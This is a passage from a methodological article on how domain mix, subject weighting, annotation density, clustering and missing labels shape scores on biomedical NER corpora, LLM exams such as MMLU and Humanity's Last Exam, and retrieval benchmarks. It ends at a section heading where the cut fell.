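Using the formula to predict a score on a *different* corpus also assumes that the system's accuracy within each stratum stays the same. This is reasonable when the items in a stratum are similar. PubTator Central's good result on tmVar fits the pattern, because human genes, an easy stratum, make up 96% of the genes in that corpus. The stratum "hereditary diseases", however, includes thousands of conditions, and a system may be far more accurate on those in one corpus than on those in another.

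### Years, journals and topics

Leaman and colleagues measured the domain mix of their nine biomedical corpora from the documents' publication records. Some of the corpora have no years in common. For example, CRAFT covers 2001 to 2007 and CellLink covers 2019 to 2025. In CHEMDNER, 97.7% of the abstracts are from 2013, while 90.8% of NCBI-Disease is from before 2000. BC5CDR has the widest range, from 1968 to 2016.

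A corpus can only include diseases that were known when its texts were written. COVID-19 appears in neither NCBI-Disease nor BC5CDR, because both corpora are older than the disease. A high score on either corpus is therefore no evidence that a program will recognize the many names for COVID-19, an ability Kühnel and Fluck needed for their search engine.

The spread over journals varies just as much. BC5CDR draws on 703 journals, with the top five supplying only 5.0% of its documents, while BioID draws on 18, with the top five supplying 83.2%. Leaman and colleagues conclude that BC5CDR's breadth in journals and decades makes claims based on it more general. That seems right for writing style and period, but less so for subject matter, since nearly all of its abstracts come from a collection about links between chemicals and diseases.

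The researchers identified topics from the MeSH terms that indexers had given each article, or from the journal's subject where those terms were inconclusive. The table shows the approximate share of articles on some of the topics in four corpora. A dash means no share is listed.

| Topic | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR | CHEMDNER | BioID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics and genomics | 28% | – | 3% | 8% |
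| Molecular biology and biochemistry | 17% | 6% | 15% | 62% |
| Chemistry and materials science | 5% | 15% | 29% | – |
| Demographic characteristics | 16% | 18% | 4% | – |
| Clinical specialties by organ system | 5% | 11% | 3% | – |
| Pharmacology | – | 6% | 6% | – |

Genetics is the largest topic in NCBI-Disease and does not appear in the table for BC5CDR, which fits what is known about how the two corpora were built. The table is otherwise a rough guide. BC5CDR's largest named topic is "demographic characteristics", which presumably reflects index terms for patients' age and sex more than the subject of the research. Pharmacology accounts for only 6%, although the corpus concentrates on the harmful effects of drugs. Leaman and colleagues describe the topic mapping as a lightweight diagnostic, not a definitive classification.

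### Which diseases the labels refer to

The labels in a corpus show its mix of concepts more directly than the topics of its articles do. MeSH arranges its concepts in a tree whose main disease branches include neoplasms (tumours) and cardiovascular diseases. A program measures *terminology coverage* by counting the labels in each branch.

Raw counts are hard to compare, because corpora differ in size and so do branches. Leaman and colleagues therefore divide each count in two ways:

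- *By the corpus's own labels.* The number of labels in a branch, divided by the number of labels in the whole corpus, is the branch's share. This is the *w* of the formula, so it shows how much the branch counts towards the score.
- *By the size of the branch.* The same number, divided by the number of concepts that the vocabulary has in that branch, shows how heavily the corpus samples that part of the vocabulary.

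A branch's share of all labels and its number of labels per concept can rank branches differently. If a corpus has 1,000 labels, with 200 in a branch of 4,000 concepts and 100 in a branch of 500, the large branch has twice the share of labels (20% against 10%), but the small branch has four times as many labels per concept (0.2 against 0.05). The share of labels helps explain what drives a score, while labels per concept helps identify which parts of medicine the corpus neglects. The second measure counts labels and not distinct concepts, so a branch in which one common disease occurs 100 times looks as well covered as a branch of the same size in which 100 diseases occur once each.

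NCBI-Disease and BC5CDR differ a good deal in the kinds of disease they label. The largest categories in NCBI-Disease are congenital and hereditary diseases (23% of labels) and neoplasms (14%). In BC5CDR, they are pathological conditions, signs and symptoms (20%) and cardiovascular diseases (17%). Chemically induced disorders account for 5.8% of the disease labels in BC5CDR and 0.05% in NCBI-Disease.

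Even 5.8% may seem low for a corpus built around diseases that chemicals cause. This is probably because annotators code the disease and not its cause. If a drug raises a patient's blood pressure, they code hypertension, which belongs to the cardiovascular branch.

Only 0.05% of the 6,892 labels in NCBI-Disease, or about three, name drug-induced disorders, which is too few to support any claim. A program that generally finds half of such names would still find all three one time in eight, and one miss would lower its measured recall by 33 points. Most of the corpus is training material, so the test portion may contain none of the three. Even a high NCBI-Disease score therefore gives a developer practically no information about whether a program recognizes drug-induced disorders.

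Chemically induced disorders alone cannot explain much of the 19-point loss between the two corpora. Recall is a weighted average, so a program that missed every one of these disorders in BC5CDR would lose at most 5.8 points of recall, while the programs in Kühnel and Fluck's comparison lost 25 on average. Apart from boundary errors, most of the loss must come from the larger branches. A program may do worse there because it is weak on a branch that makes up more of the second corpus, or because the second corpus contains different diseases from the same branch. The second reason is likely to matter a lot, since the two corpora share relatively few disease concepts.

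Leaman and colleagues go further and write that the two corpora "measure fundamentally distinct capabilities", but their figures do not quite establish this. Shares show how much weight a corpus gives each branch. A difference in shares changes scores only if accuracy also differs between branches, and the framework does not include running any system to check that. BioBERT's results after training on both corpora also suggest that one program can learn both sets of skills without much conflict. The safer conclusion is that a good score on one corpus is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

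In the chemical corpora, the errors match the concept shares more closely. Organic chemicals make up 37% of the chemical labels in BC5CDR and heterocyclic compounds another 28%, and these two branches contain most small-molecule drugs. NLM-Chem is more varied, with 18% inorganic chemicals and 12% amino acids, peptides and proteins. After training on BC5CDR, BioNER-LLaMA2 missed names in NLM-Chem that belong to the branches NLM-Chem emphasizes, such as the symbols for sulfur and oxygen and the amino acids. The one-letter names or NLM-Chem's guidelines may also explain some of the errors, so the match is only suggestive.

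### Concepts that the terminology lacks

Terminology coverage includes only names that have identifiers. A new disease, a rare condition without an entry or an uncatalogued cell type does not fall in any branch. Two corpora can therefore have identical coverage figures even if one is full of new diseases and the other has none.

Annotators who find a name with no code of its own can mark it without a code. The name then counts when a program is scored on finding names, but not when it is scored on linking them to codes. Annotators can also choose the code of a broader concept, such as dermatitis for "rosaceiform dermatitis", but the coverage figures then record a common disease where the text has an unusual one. Or the guidelines may tell them to skip the name, in which case a program that finds it loses precision.

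Translating from one vocabulary to another also removes names. It removed nearly half of the disease labels in MedMentions when Sänger and colleagues tested their five tools. The untranslatable diseases are probably rarer than the others, and if so, the remaining test is easier than the full corpus.

Leaman and colleagues note that their coverage figures depend on the version of the vocabulary. A later version may have a code for a disease that an earlier one lacked. It also has more concepts in some branches, which lowers the number of labels per concept there even though the corpus is unchanged. Researchers who compare coverage across corpora need to use the same version for all of them.

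Knowing about missing concepts often matters most to people who build search tools for new research, because their users look for new diseases and compounds. Coverage statistics can't help them much, so they would have to count the unlinked names separately and read a sample.

### Subject shares of general-knowledge exams

Exams for language models use broad labels such as "knowledge" or "expert-level", but the share of questions from each subject varies widely. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects. Professional law alone supplies 1,534 of them. The same answers can produce two different MMLU scores because professional law has 11% of the weight if a developer pools all the questions, but only 1/57, or less than 2%, if the developer averages the subject scores.

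Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor, contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). A third exam, *MMMU*, covers university subjects with questions that combine text and images.

| Exam | Test questions | Approximate shares |
|---|---|---|
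| MMLU | 14,042 | humanities 34%, social sciences 22%, science and mathematics 22%, other 22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% |
| MMMU | 10,500 | technology and engineering 27%, science 23%, health and medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, humanities and social sciences 9% |

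The humanities and social sciences make up more than half of MMLU and about a tenth of each of the other two exams, although the exams' categories do not match exactly. MMLU, for example, counts law among the humanities and puts medicine under "other".

Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam because its makers wanted problems that test deep reasoning of a kind useful in many fields. As a result, a model that improves by ten points in mathematics gains 4.1 points overall, while the same improvement in chemistry adds 0.7. A model that is 20 points better than its rival in mathematics and ten points worse in each of the other seven categories would still score higher overall, by 0.41 × 20 − 0.59 × 10 = 2.3 points. A reader who took the total as a measure of general expert knowledge would choose the model that is worse in seven of the eight categories.

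The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that mathematics and science are strongly represented, and the paper gives separate results for each category for readers who care about one field. The reliability of the answer key also varies by category. Experts who checked samples of the public questions disagreed with about 15% of the answers, while a targeted review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement with about 18%.

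A new version of an exam can change its mix of subjects and concepts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond in its current index. Scores on the two versions are comparable only if their subjects and difficulty are similar. The same applies to coding tests, whose tasks come from particular software repositories.

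### Translated and native exams

Developers often measure a model's ability in a language such as Swedish by translating MMLU. Translation preserves each topic's share of the questions, so a topic missing from the English original is also missing from the Swedish version. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such translations are an adequate substitute for exams written in the language itself.

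One study tested 29 language models, ranging from under 1.7 billion parameters to more than 70 billion. It used machine-translated MMLU questions in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and seven sets of questions written in those languages. Skolprov combines the Swedish university entrance exam with licensing exams for doctors, dentists and other health workers. Exam-ET comes from Estonian school exams, and the two INCLUDE sets also consist of local exam questions. NRK-Quiz comes from Norway's public broadcaster, and the Danish set comes from the official citizenship and residence tests. SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events.

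For each pairing, the researchers ranked the models on both tests and computed Kendall's tau. Setting ties aside, tau is the share of model pairs that the two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| Native test | Language | Questions | Kendall's tau | Top five in common | Added predictive value of translated MMLU |
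|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | Swedish | 545 | .89 | 5 | robust |
| Exam-ET | Estonian | 1,614 | .88 | 5 | robust |
| INCLUDE-LT | Lithuanian | 534 | .87 | 5 | robust |
| NRK-Quiz | Norwegian | 3,600 | .85 | 4 | robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | Danish | 668 | .82 | 3 | marginal |
| INCLUDE-ET | Estonian | 224 | .72 | 3 | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | Swedish | 1,292 | .51 | 3 | not significant |

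Twenty-nine models form 406 pairs. A tau of .89 means that the two tests order roughly 22 of those pairs differently, and a tau of .51 means that they order roughly 100 differently.

High agreement might mean only that large models do better than small ones on everything. To account for this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score and checked whether the prediction improved. They called the improvement robust if it was statistically significant, if resampling the models gave an effect clearly above zero, and if it held when they left out each of the 17 model families in turn.

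For Skolprov, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models, the largest gain of the seven. For Exam-ET the gain was only 2.4%, but size and reading ability already explained 95.4%, so the translated score accounted for about half of what was left. For SwedishFacts the gain was 3.5%, but this could easily be chance (*p* = .242).

Thellmann and colleagues interpret the results as a gradient, with translated MMLU working best as a substitute where the native test covers similar school and university subjects, and worst where it asks about local matters. The two ends of the table fit this reading. GPT-5.2, which the researchers used to label the native questions, labeled 14.3% of Skolprov and 97.8% of SwedishFacts as requiring culturally specific knowledge. Human annotators had earlier put the share at 27.8% for a set of MMLU questions.

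The tests in the middle of the table fit the pattern less well. NRK-Quiz covers Norwegian culture, geography and current affairs, yet translated MMLU ranks the models in nearly the same order. About 95% of the Danish citizenship questions are culturally specific, but tau is still .82. Across the six multiple-choice pairings, the trend with cultural content is not statistically significant. SwedishFacts is the only test on which models must write an answer instead of choosing one, so its low agreement could come from the format rather than the cultural content. The researchers say their design cannot separate the two explanations. The weak result for INCLUDE-ET may be due to its having only 224 questions.

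Thellmann and colleagues found similar evidence within translated MMLU. They ranked the models separately on the culturally specific and culturally neutral questions, and the two rankings agreed closely, with tau between .91 and .94. Changing the balance between the two kinds of question would therefore do little to the order of these models, though it could still change their scores. A developer who wants to know whether a model knows enough about Sweden to serve Swedish users needs questions about Sweden, even if a translated test would put much the same models at the top.

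### Questions chosen because models missed them

Benchmark makers sometimes select questions by testing them on existing models. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI say that the low scores at launch were therefore partly by design.

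Such a filter changes the mix of questions within each subject, which subject shares do not reveal. It removes the questions those models could already answer, so the ones that remain represent the weaknesses of a few models at a particular time. The score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would answer an expert's ordinary questions correctly.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar filter to easy questions. It began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by leading models. From a pilot set of 500 questions, the team derived 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or identifying colours, and wrote new questions for each. One asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to be simple and easy for people, and failure by a leading model had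 to seem absurd. At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

Each surviving question became the seed of a family of four close variants. The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 of the 23 abilities. The abilities do not count equally, since 52 questions test following constraints on the form of an answer and eight test causal reasoning.

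The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter rule, which gives credit for a family of four question variants only if the model gets all four right across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models are less reliable than ordinary scores suggest. The strict score is necessarily lower because it requires many correct answers in a row, but the differences among models are informative. Strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among the 12 models in the main comparison.

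Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. That share depends on how often models fail on images and how many of the questions include them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 questions combine text with an image and 228 are text only, so 58% include images. If every question were equally hard, at most 58% of the errors would involve images. An error share of 73% implies that models went wrong on image questions at least about twice as often as on text questions. If only a fifth of the questions had images and models still went wrong twice as often on them, visual errors would make up about a third of the total.

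Even the twofold difference depends partly on the filter. Visual tasks were included based on how hard they were for the five models used to screen the questions, so a different panel would have left a different set. The difference between images and text in everyday use could be larger or smaller.

Other results suggest that at least one of the weaknesses, counting, is real. Rojas reports that miscounting objects caused 23% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Counting also has the highest failure rate in *HumanSightBench*, at 61.8% across all models, compared with 37.2% for recognizing text. Adding more counting questions to an exam would therefore lower most models' total scores, but it would change their ranking only if some models count much better than others.

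## How does the density of labels affect a score and its certainty?

Two corpora can cover the same diseases in the same proportions and still have very different numbers of labels. *Annotation density*, the number of labels per document or per word, affects both the score a program gets and how far anyone can trust it. The table uses Leaman and colleagues' counts for their nine corpora. Its last column divides total labels by total tokens, which are roughly words.

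| Corpus | Kind of text | Labels per document | Labels per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | full articles | 1,027.0 | 15.3 |
| NLM-Chem | full articles | 255.6 | 4.9 |
| JNLPBA | abstracts | 24.9 | 10.6 |
| BC5CDR | abstracts | 19.5 | 9.9 |
| AnatEM | abstracts | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| NCBI-Disease | abstracts | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| CHEMDNER | abstracts | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| BioID | figure captions | 7.5 | 13.3 |
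| CellLink | passages | 7.3 | 6.5 |

CRAFT has 140 times as many labels per document as CellLink but only 2.4 times as many per word, because a CRAFT article averages about 6,700 words and a CellLink passage about 114. NLM-Chem ranks second of the nine corpora in labels per document but seventh in labels per word. Density also depends on how many types of name the annotators looked for, which was 11 in CRAFT and one in NLM-Chem.

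The reported label density can vary even for a single corpus. In *Concept annotation in the CRAFT corpus*, Bada, Eckert and colleagues (2012) report an average of 1,491 labels per article for the 67 articles they released first. That is about 45% more than the average of 1,027 for all 97 articles, probably because the two counts include different versions or layers of the labels.

*ScienceExamCER* (Smith, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly different measure for general text, the share of words that carry at least one label. A three-word name counts as three labelled words instead of one label. The share is 75% in the paper's own corpus of school science questions, which has 601 categories and labels for even common verbs. In four widely used corpora for named entity recognition, it is 12% (OntoNotes 5), 19% (CoNLL 2003), 25% (BBN) and 59% (GUM). GUM's figure is high partly because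 two catch-all categories, "object" and "abstract", account for about 40% of its labelled words.

### Why precision is lower when names are rare

A program that makes mistakes at exactly the same rates on two corpora will have lower precision on the one with fewer names per word. Suppose the program decides for each word whether it belongs to a disease name. Let *p* be the share of words that do. The hit rate *h* is the share of those words that the program marks, which is the same as its recall. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of all other words that it marks by mistake. Correct marks then make up *ph* of all the words in the text and false ones make up (1 − *p*)*f*, so

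precision = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A program can score higher on a corpus with denser labels even if it is no better at telling disease words from other words. For example, a program might have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In 1,000 words of which 5% belong to disease names, it marks 45 of the 50 disease words and 19 of the 950 others. Its precision is 45/64, or 0.70, and its F1 is 0.79. If 30% of the words belong to disease names, it marks 270 of the 300 disease words and 14 of the 700 others, which raises its precision to 0.95 and its F1 to 0.92.

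| Share of words in names | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Density can also change which of two programs scores higher. An eager program might have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and a cautious one might have rates of 85% and 1%. When 5% of words belong to names, the cautious program scores 0.83 and the eager one 0.75. At 30%, the eager program scores 0.94 and the cautious one 0.91. The ranking changes because missed names make up a larger share of the errors as density rises.

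Real evaluations usually score whole names instead of single words, and a text has no natural count of strings that are not names, so nobody can state a false-alarm rate in quite this way. Error rates also rarely stay fixed, because a program trained on dense text learns to expect many names, and dense text may be easier or harder for other reasons. The formula therefore predicts scores on a new corpus poorly, but it explains why F1 scores from corpora of different density are hard to compare.

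### Labels from the same document

A program's answers within one article tend to be right or wrong together, so labels from one article give a less precise estimate of the program's accuracy than the same number of labels from separate articles. A program that misreads a name once will often misread it again, and a distinct name occurs about four times on average within a CRAFT article, compared with 1.2 times within a CellLink passage.

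Human annotators also repeat the same decision across many mentions. One CRAFT article mentions a type of white blood cell several dozen times. One annotator coded every mention as "granulocyte", and another coded them all as "mature neutrophil", a narrower concept. Bada and colleagues attribute a large drop in measured agreement between annotators almost entirely to this single difference of opinion.

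Survey statisticians have a standard correction for such clustering, the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. It is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every observation were independent. For clusters of equal size,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within clusters. In other words, *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute for *m* when clusters are unequal. A design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider, because the width grows with the square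 root.

Nobody has published *ρ* for a program's errors on CRAFT or NCBI-Disease in the work discussed here, so the following table assumes three values.

| Assumed correlation | CRAFT's 99,623 labels are worth | NCBI-Disease's 6,892 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 16,300 | about 6,600 |
| 0.02 | about 4,600 | about 6,000 |
| 0.10 | about 960 | about 3,900 |

If labels in the same document have a correlation of only 0.02, CRAFT provides the equivalent of fewer independent labels than NCBI-Disease, even though it has 14 times as many labels. The two corpora provide the same number at a correlation of about 0.015. A score uses only the test documents, so the actual numbers would be smaller for both corpora.

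More labels per article cannot solve the problem. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of articles divided by *ρ*, a limit that only more articles would raise. For CRAFT, with 97 articles and a *ρ* of 0.02, the limit is 97/0.02, or 4,850.

The correlation, and therefore the effective sample size, also depends on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 rows of data from documents were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a threshold at the median and about 621 for one at the 95th percentile. A program's misses could likewise cluster more strongly than its false alarms, and its recall would then be less certain than a single effective sample size for the corpus suggests.

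### Test questions that share a passage

Many tests of language models have the same structure, with several questions about one passage or several versions of one problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for them. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the developers had drawn a different set of questions. The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent. The clustered version adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group:

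SE<sub>clustered</sub><sup>2</sup> = SE<sub>usual</sub><sup>2</sup> + (1/*n*<sup>2</sup>) × the sum of (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*)(*s*<sub>j</sub> − *s̄*),

where *n* is the number of questions, *s*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>j</sub> are the scores on two different questions in one group, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If a model tends to get both questions about a passage right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If its results within a group are unrelated, they cancel out.

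Miller, who works at Anthropic, computed both versions for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, each in several languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Effective questions |
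|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

For DROP, the 95% margin of error widens from about 0.9 points to 2.6 when the calculation accounts for correlation between questions about the same passage. RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size is nearly three times as large. These ratios imply correlations of very roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H, all well above the 0.02 assumed for CRAFT. The right figure for CRAFT remains uncertain, because questions about one short passage may have more in common than the names in a long article.

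*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for advice on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case. It has an average of about 45 questions generated from each maintenance rule, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. The design effect is about 40, so its roughly 5,200 questions give only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scores 75%, the margin of error is 7.5 points instead of 1.2. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 scored within one point of each other, so the benchmark cannot separate them.

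Clustering often matters less for the *difference* between two models than for either model's own score. Both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so comparing them question by question cancels much of the shared variation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives design effects for such comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with its 14 subjects as the clusters. For the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten, the median design effect was 1.88, which widens a confidence interval by 37%. For two pairs, it was 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mostly from a few subjects. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 clusters.

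*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) offers free software for computing error bars on benchmark scores. One of its methods repeatedly resamples whole groups of questions and measures how much the score changes. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Chandrahas calls three an upper limit because a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive. But only total scores were public, so the analysis assumed that questions were independent, and any clustering by subject would tend to raise the number of non-significant gaps.

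### Correct answers that nobody labelled

Labels can also be sparse because the annotators labelled only some of the right answers. When a program finds one they missed, it is counted as an error. If annotators miss a tenth of the disease names in a corpus, a program that finds every name and makes no mistakes has a measured precision of 90%.

The problem is most serious in tests of document retrieval, where a system ranks documents by how well they answer a query. Nobody can read millions of documents for every query, so annotators judge a small selection, and the scoring rule treats everything else as irrelevant. In its simplest form, a common measure called nDCG@10 gives each relevant document in the top ten a score of 1/log<sub>2</sub>(rank + 1), then divides the total by the highest total possible. If a query has only one document labelled relevant, and a system ranks it second, behind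 an equally good document without a label, the system scores 0.63 instead of 1.

*BEIR* (2021), a collection of 18 retrieval datasets, includes a relabelling experiment on one of them, TREC-COVID, a set of questions about COVID-19. TREC-COVID's original annotators had judged documents that earlier systems found. The BEIR researchers looked for unjudged documents in the top ten results of newer systems. They judged 980 query-document pairs by the original guidelines, without knowing which system had returned them, and recomputed the scores.

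| System | Method | Unjudged in top ten | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | matches words | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| docT5query | matches words, after adding likely queries to each document | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| ANCE | compares learned representations of meaning | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | compares learned representations of meaning | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
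| BM25 + re-ranker | neural network reorders BM25's results | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

Adding the missing labels moved ANCE from a virtual tie with BM25 to a lead of almost seven points, and also put it ahead of docT5query. The original judgments had favoured systems that match words, because those systems had found most of the documents selected for annotation. The re-ranker ranked first both before and after the labels were added.

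MS MARCO, a large set of real queries to the search engine Bing, has even sparser labels. An annotator saw ten passages per query and picked one that contained an answer. In the development set, 94% of the 6,980 queries have only one labelled passage. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, asked crowd workers to compare the labelled passage with a neural ranking program's first choice. Where the two differed, the workers preferred the program's choice 58.6% of the time.

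For each of 500 queries, the team then had workers pick the best passage from the originally labeled one and those that 12 programs ranked first. Each program's score on these new labels is the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the workers' pick. A hypothetical program that always ranks the originally labeled passage first would score only 0.332, while real programs near the top of the leaderboard scored between 0.50 and 0.58. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of 16 programs was 0.65, and the top places changed most.

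These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Arabzadeh and colleagues left out queries on which all the programs agreed with the original label, and they estimate that about a third of the workers' choices were mistaken. The new labels also favour the programs that supplied the candidates.

More recent evidence is similar, with larger effects for stronger systems. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained models that write out their reasoning before judging a passage. On TREC DL19, a retrieval test from 2019, their largest model scored 66.0, ten points below the older RankLLaMA-7B. About 18% of its top-ten passages had no label, compared with 4% for RankLLaMA-7B. After the team added the missing labels and corrected some old ones, their model scored 80.1 and RankLLaMA-7B 76.9. Because the team relabelled a test of their own model, an independent repeat would be more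 convincing.

Large language models have made it cheap to relabel datasets, and the new labels show how many relevant documents the original ones missed. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) describes an effort that added 116,622 judgments to seven retrieval datasets, including part of MS MARCO. About a quarter of these judgments identified relevant passages that the datasets had counted as irrelevant. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) reports that relabelling with GPT-4o raised the average number of relevant documents per query from 0.81 to 9.11 in one medical dataset and from 1.42 to 19.94 in another. A model may well label documents as relevant more readily than a doctor would, but the original labels could be nearly complete only if the model were wrong about most of the documents it added.

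Human judgments suggest that sparse labels miss a lot. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere paid 46 people to grade documents without seeing the benchmarks' labels. Between a document that people found useful and one that they did not, the benchmarks' sparse labels rated the useful one higher with a probability of 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and ties count as half. Labels that a language model made for every candidate document reached 0.910. Most of the documents came from cases in which the two kinds of label disagreed about which system was better, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample. The sparse labels also failed to separate 14 ranking programs properly on 45.6% of the queries in one collection, where all the programs got a perfect score, all got zero, or at least half of the pairs tied.

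Missing labels can also lead evaluators to penalise correct answers. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents should decline to answer when the documents don't contain the answer. Evaluators sometimes assume that the answer is absent whenever none of the retrieved documents has a label. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this assumption on 858 questions with four retrieval programs. Of the document sets without a label, 28% contained the answer with the weakest program and 72% with the strongest. Evaluators who make this assumption mark a model wrong for answering correctly from such a set and right for declining.

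The shortcut's precision in detecting missing answers fell from 0.68 to 0.10. Much of that fall follows from the precision formula, because strong retrieval programs leave few questions with missing answers (42, compared with 386 for the weakest). But the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which does not depend on how rare such cases are, also fell, from 0.52 to 0.15. A language model decided which document sets contained the answer, though a blind check by a different model found a similar decline in precision, from 0.70 to 0.21. Another model answered 62–67% of the disputed questions correctly with the documents from the three weaker programs, and only 1% without documents.

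Some researchers consider sparse labels good enough for ranking systems because more labels would change the scores but probably not the conclusions. *Mr. TyDi* (2021), a multilingual retrieval benchmark with about one labelled answer per question, defends the practice by arguing that findings from MS MARCO's sparse labels largely agree with those from fuller judgments. In *ProSearch* (2026), a benchmark for finding laboratory protocols, adding relevant passages from a pool of near misses changed average scores only slightly and left the order of the systems largely intact. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reports that correcting missing labels raised average scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points, although stronger systems gained more.

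These results are compatible with the others if the damage from missing labels depends on how much the tested systems differ from those that supplied the documents for labelling. When both find much the same documents, few good answers lack a label. When a new kind of system arrives, as ANCE and the reasoning models did, its best results are the most likely to be unlabelled. A quick check is to compare the share of unlabelled documents in each system's top ten. If the shares differ widely, the ranking is suspect.

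### Full articles or many abstracts

Dense full-text corpora such as CRAFT have advantages that the design effect does not capture. They test how well a program handles long documents, the different language of methods and results sections, and names that recur in many contexts. Leaman and colleagues conclude that full-text corpora are more realistic at the document level, while abstracts or passages cover more contexts on a fixed budget. CRAFT's annotators also aimed to mark nearly every mention of every concept in nine vocabularies, which reduces the risk that a program gets no credit for finding a real name. The annotation took tens of thousands of hours over more than four years.

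A team that can make 5,000 labels could use them on about five articles as dense as CRAFT's or about 575 abstracts as dense as those in NCBI-Disease. If the correlation within documents is 0.02, the articles provide the equivalent of about 240 independent labels and the abstracts about 4,300, or 18 times as many. Each label in an article probably takes less work, since the annotator has to understand only one study, but hardly 18 times less.

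The averaging method also matters more in dense corpora. *Micro-averaging* pools all the mentions, while *macro-averaging* takes the mean of the documents' scores. MMLU involves the same choice, between pooling its questions and averaging its subject scores. In the first release of CRAFT, the number of cell-type labels per article ranges from 0 to 435, with a median of 58. The article with 435 labels has 7.6% of the weight in a micro-averaged score but 1.5% in a macro-averaged score over the 67 articles.

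Suppose a program finds half of the 435 cell types in one article and 95% of the 58 in another. Its recall is 55% over all mentions, but 72.5% when averaged over the two documents. The pooled figure is more useful to someone who wants to extract as many facts as possible from a large collection. The average over documents is more useful to someone who reads one article at a time and wants each to be processed well. However, it counts an article with three labels as much as one with 400, and recall is undefined for an article with none, so the evaluator has to decide whether to leave that article out. Labels remain clustered within documents under either average, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole documents.

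## How do varied names and repeated names change what is tested?

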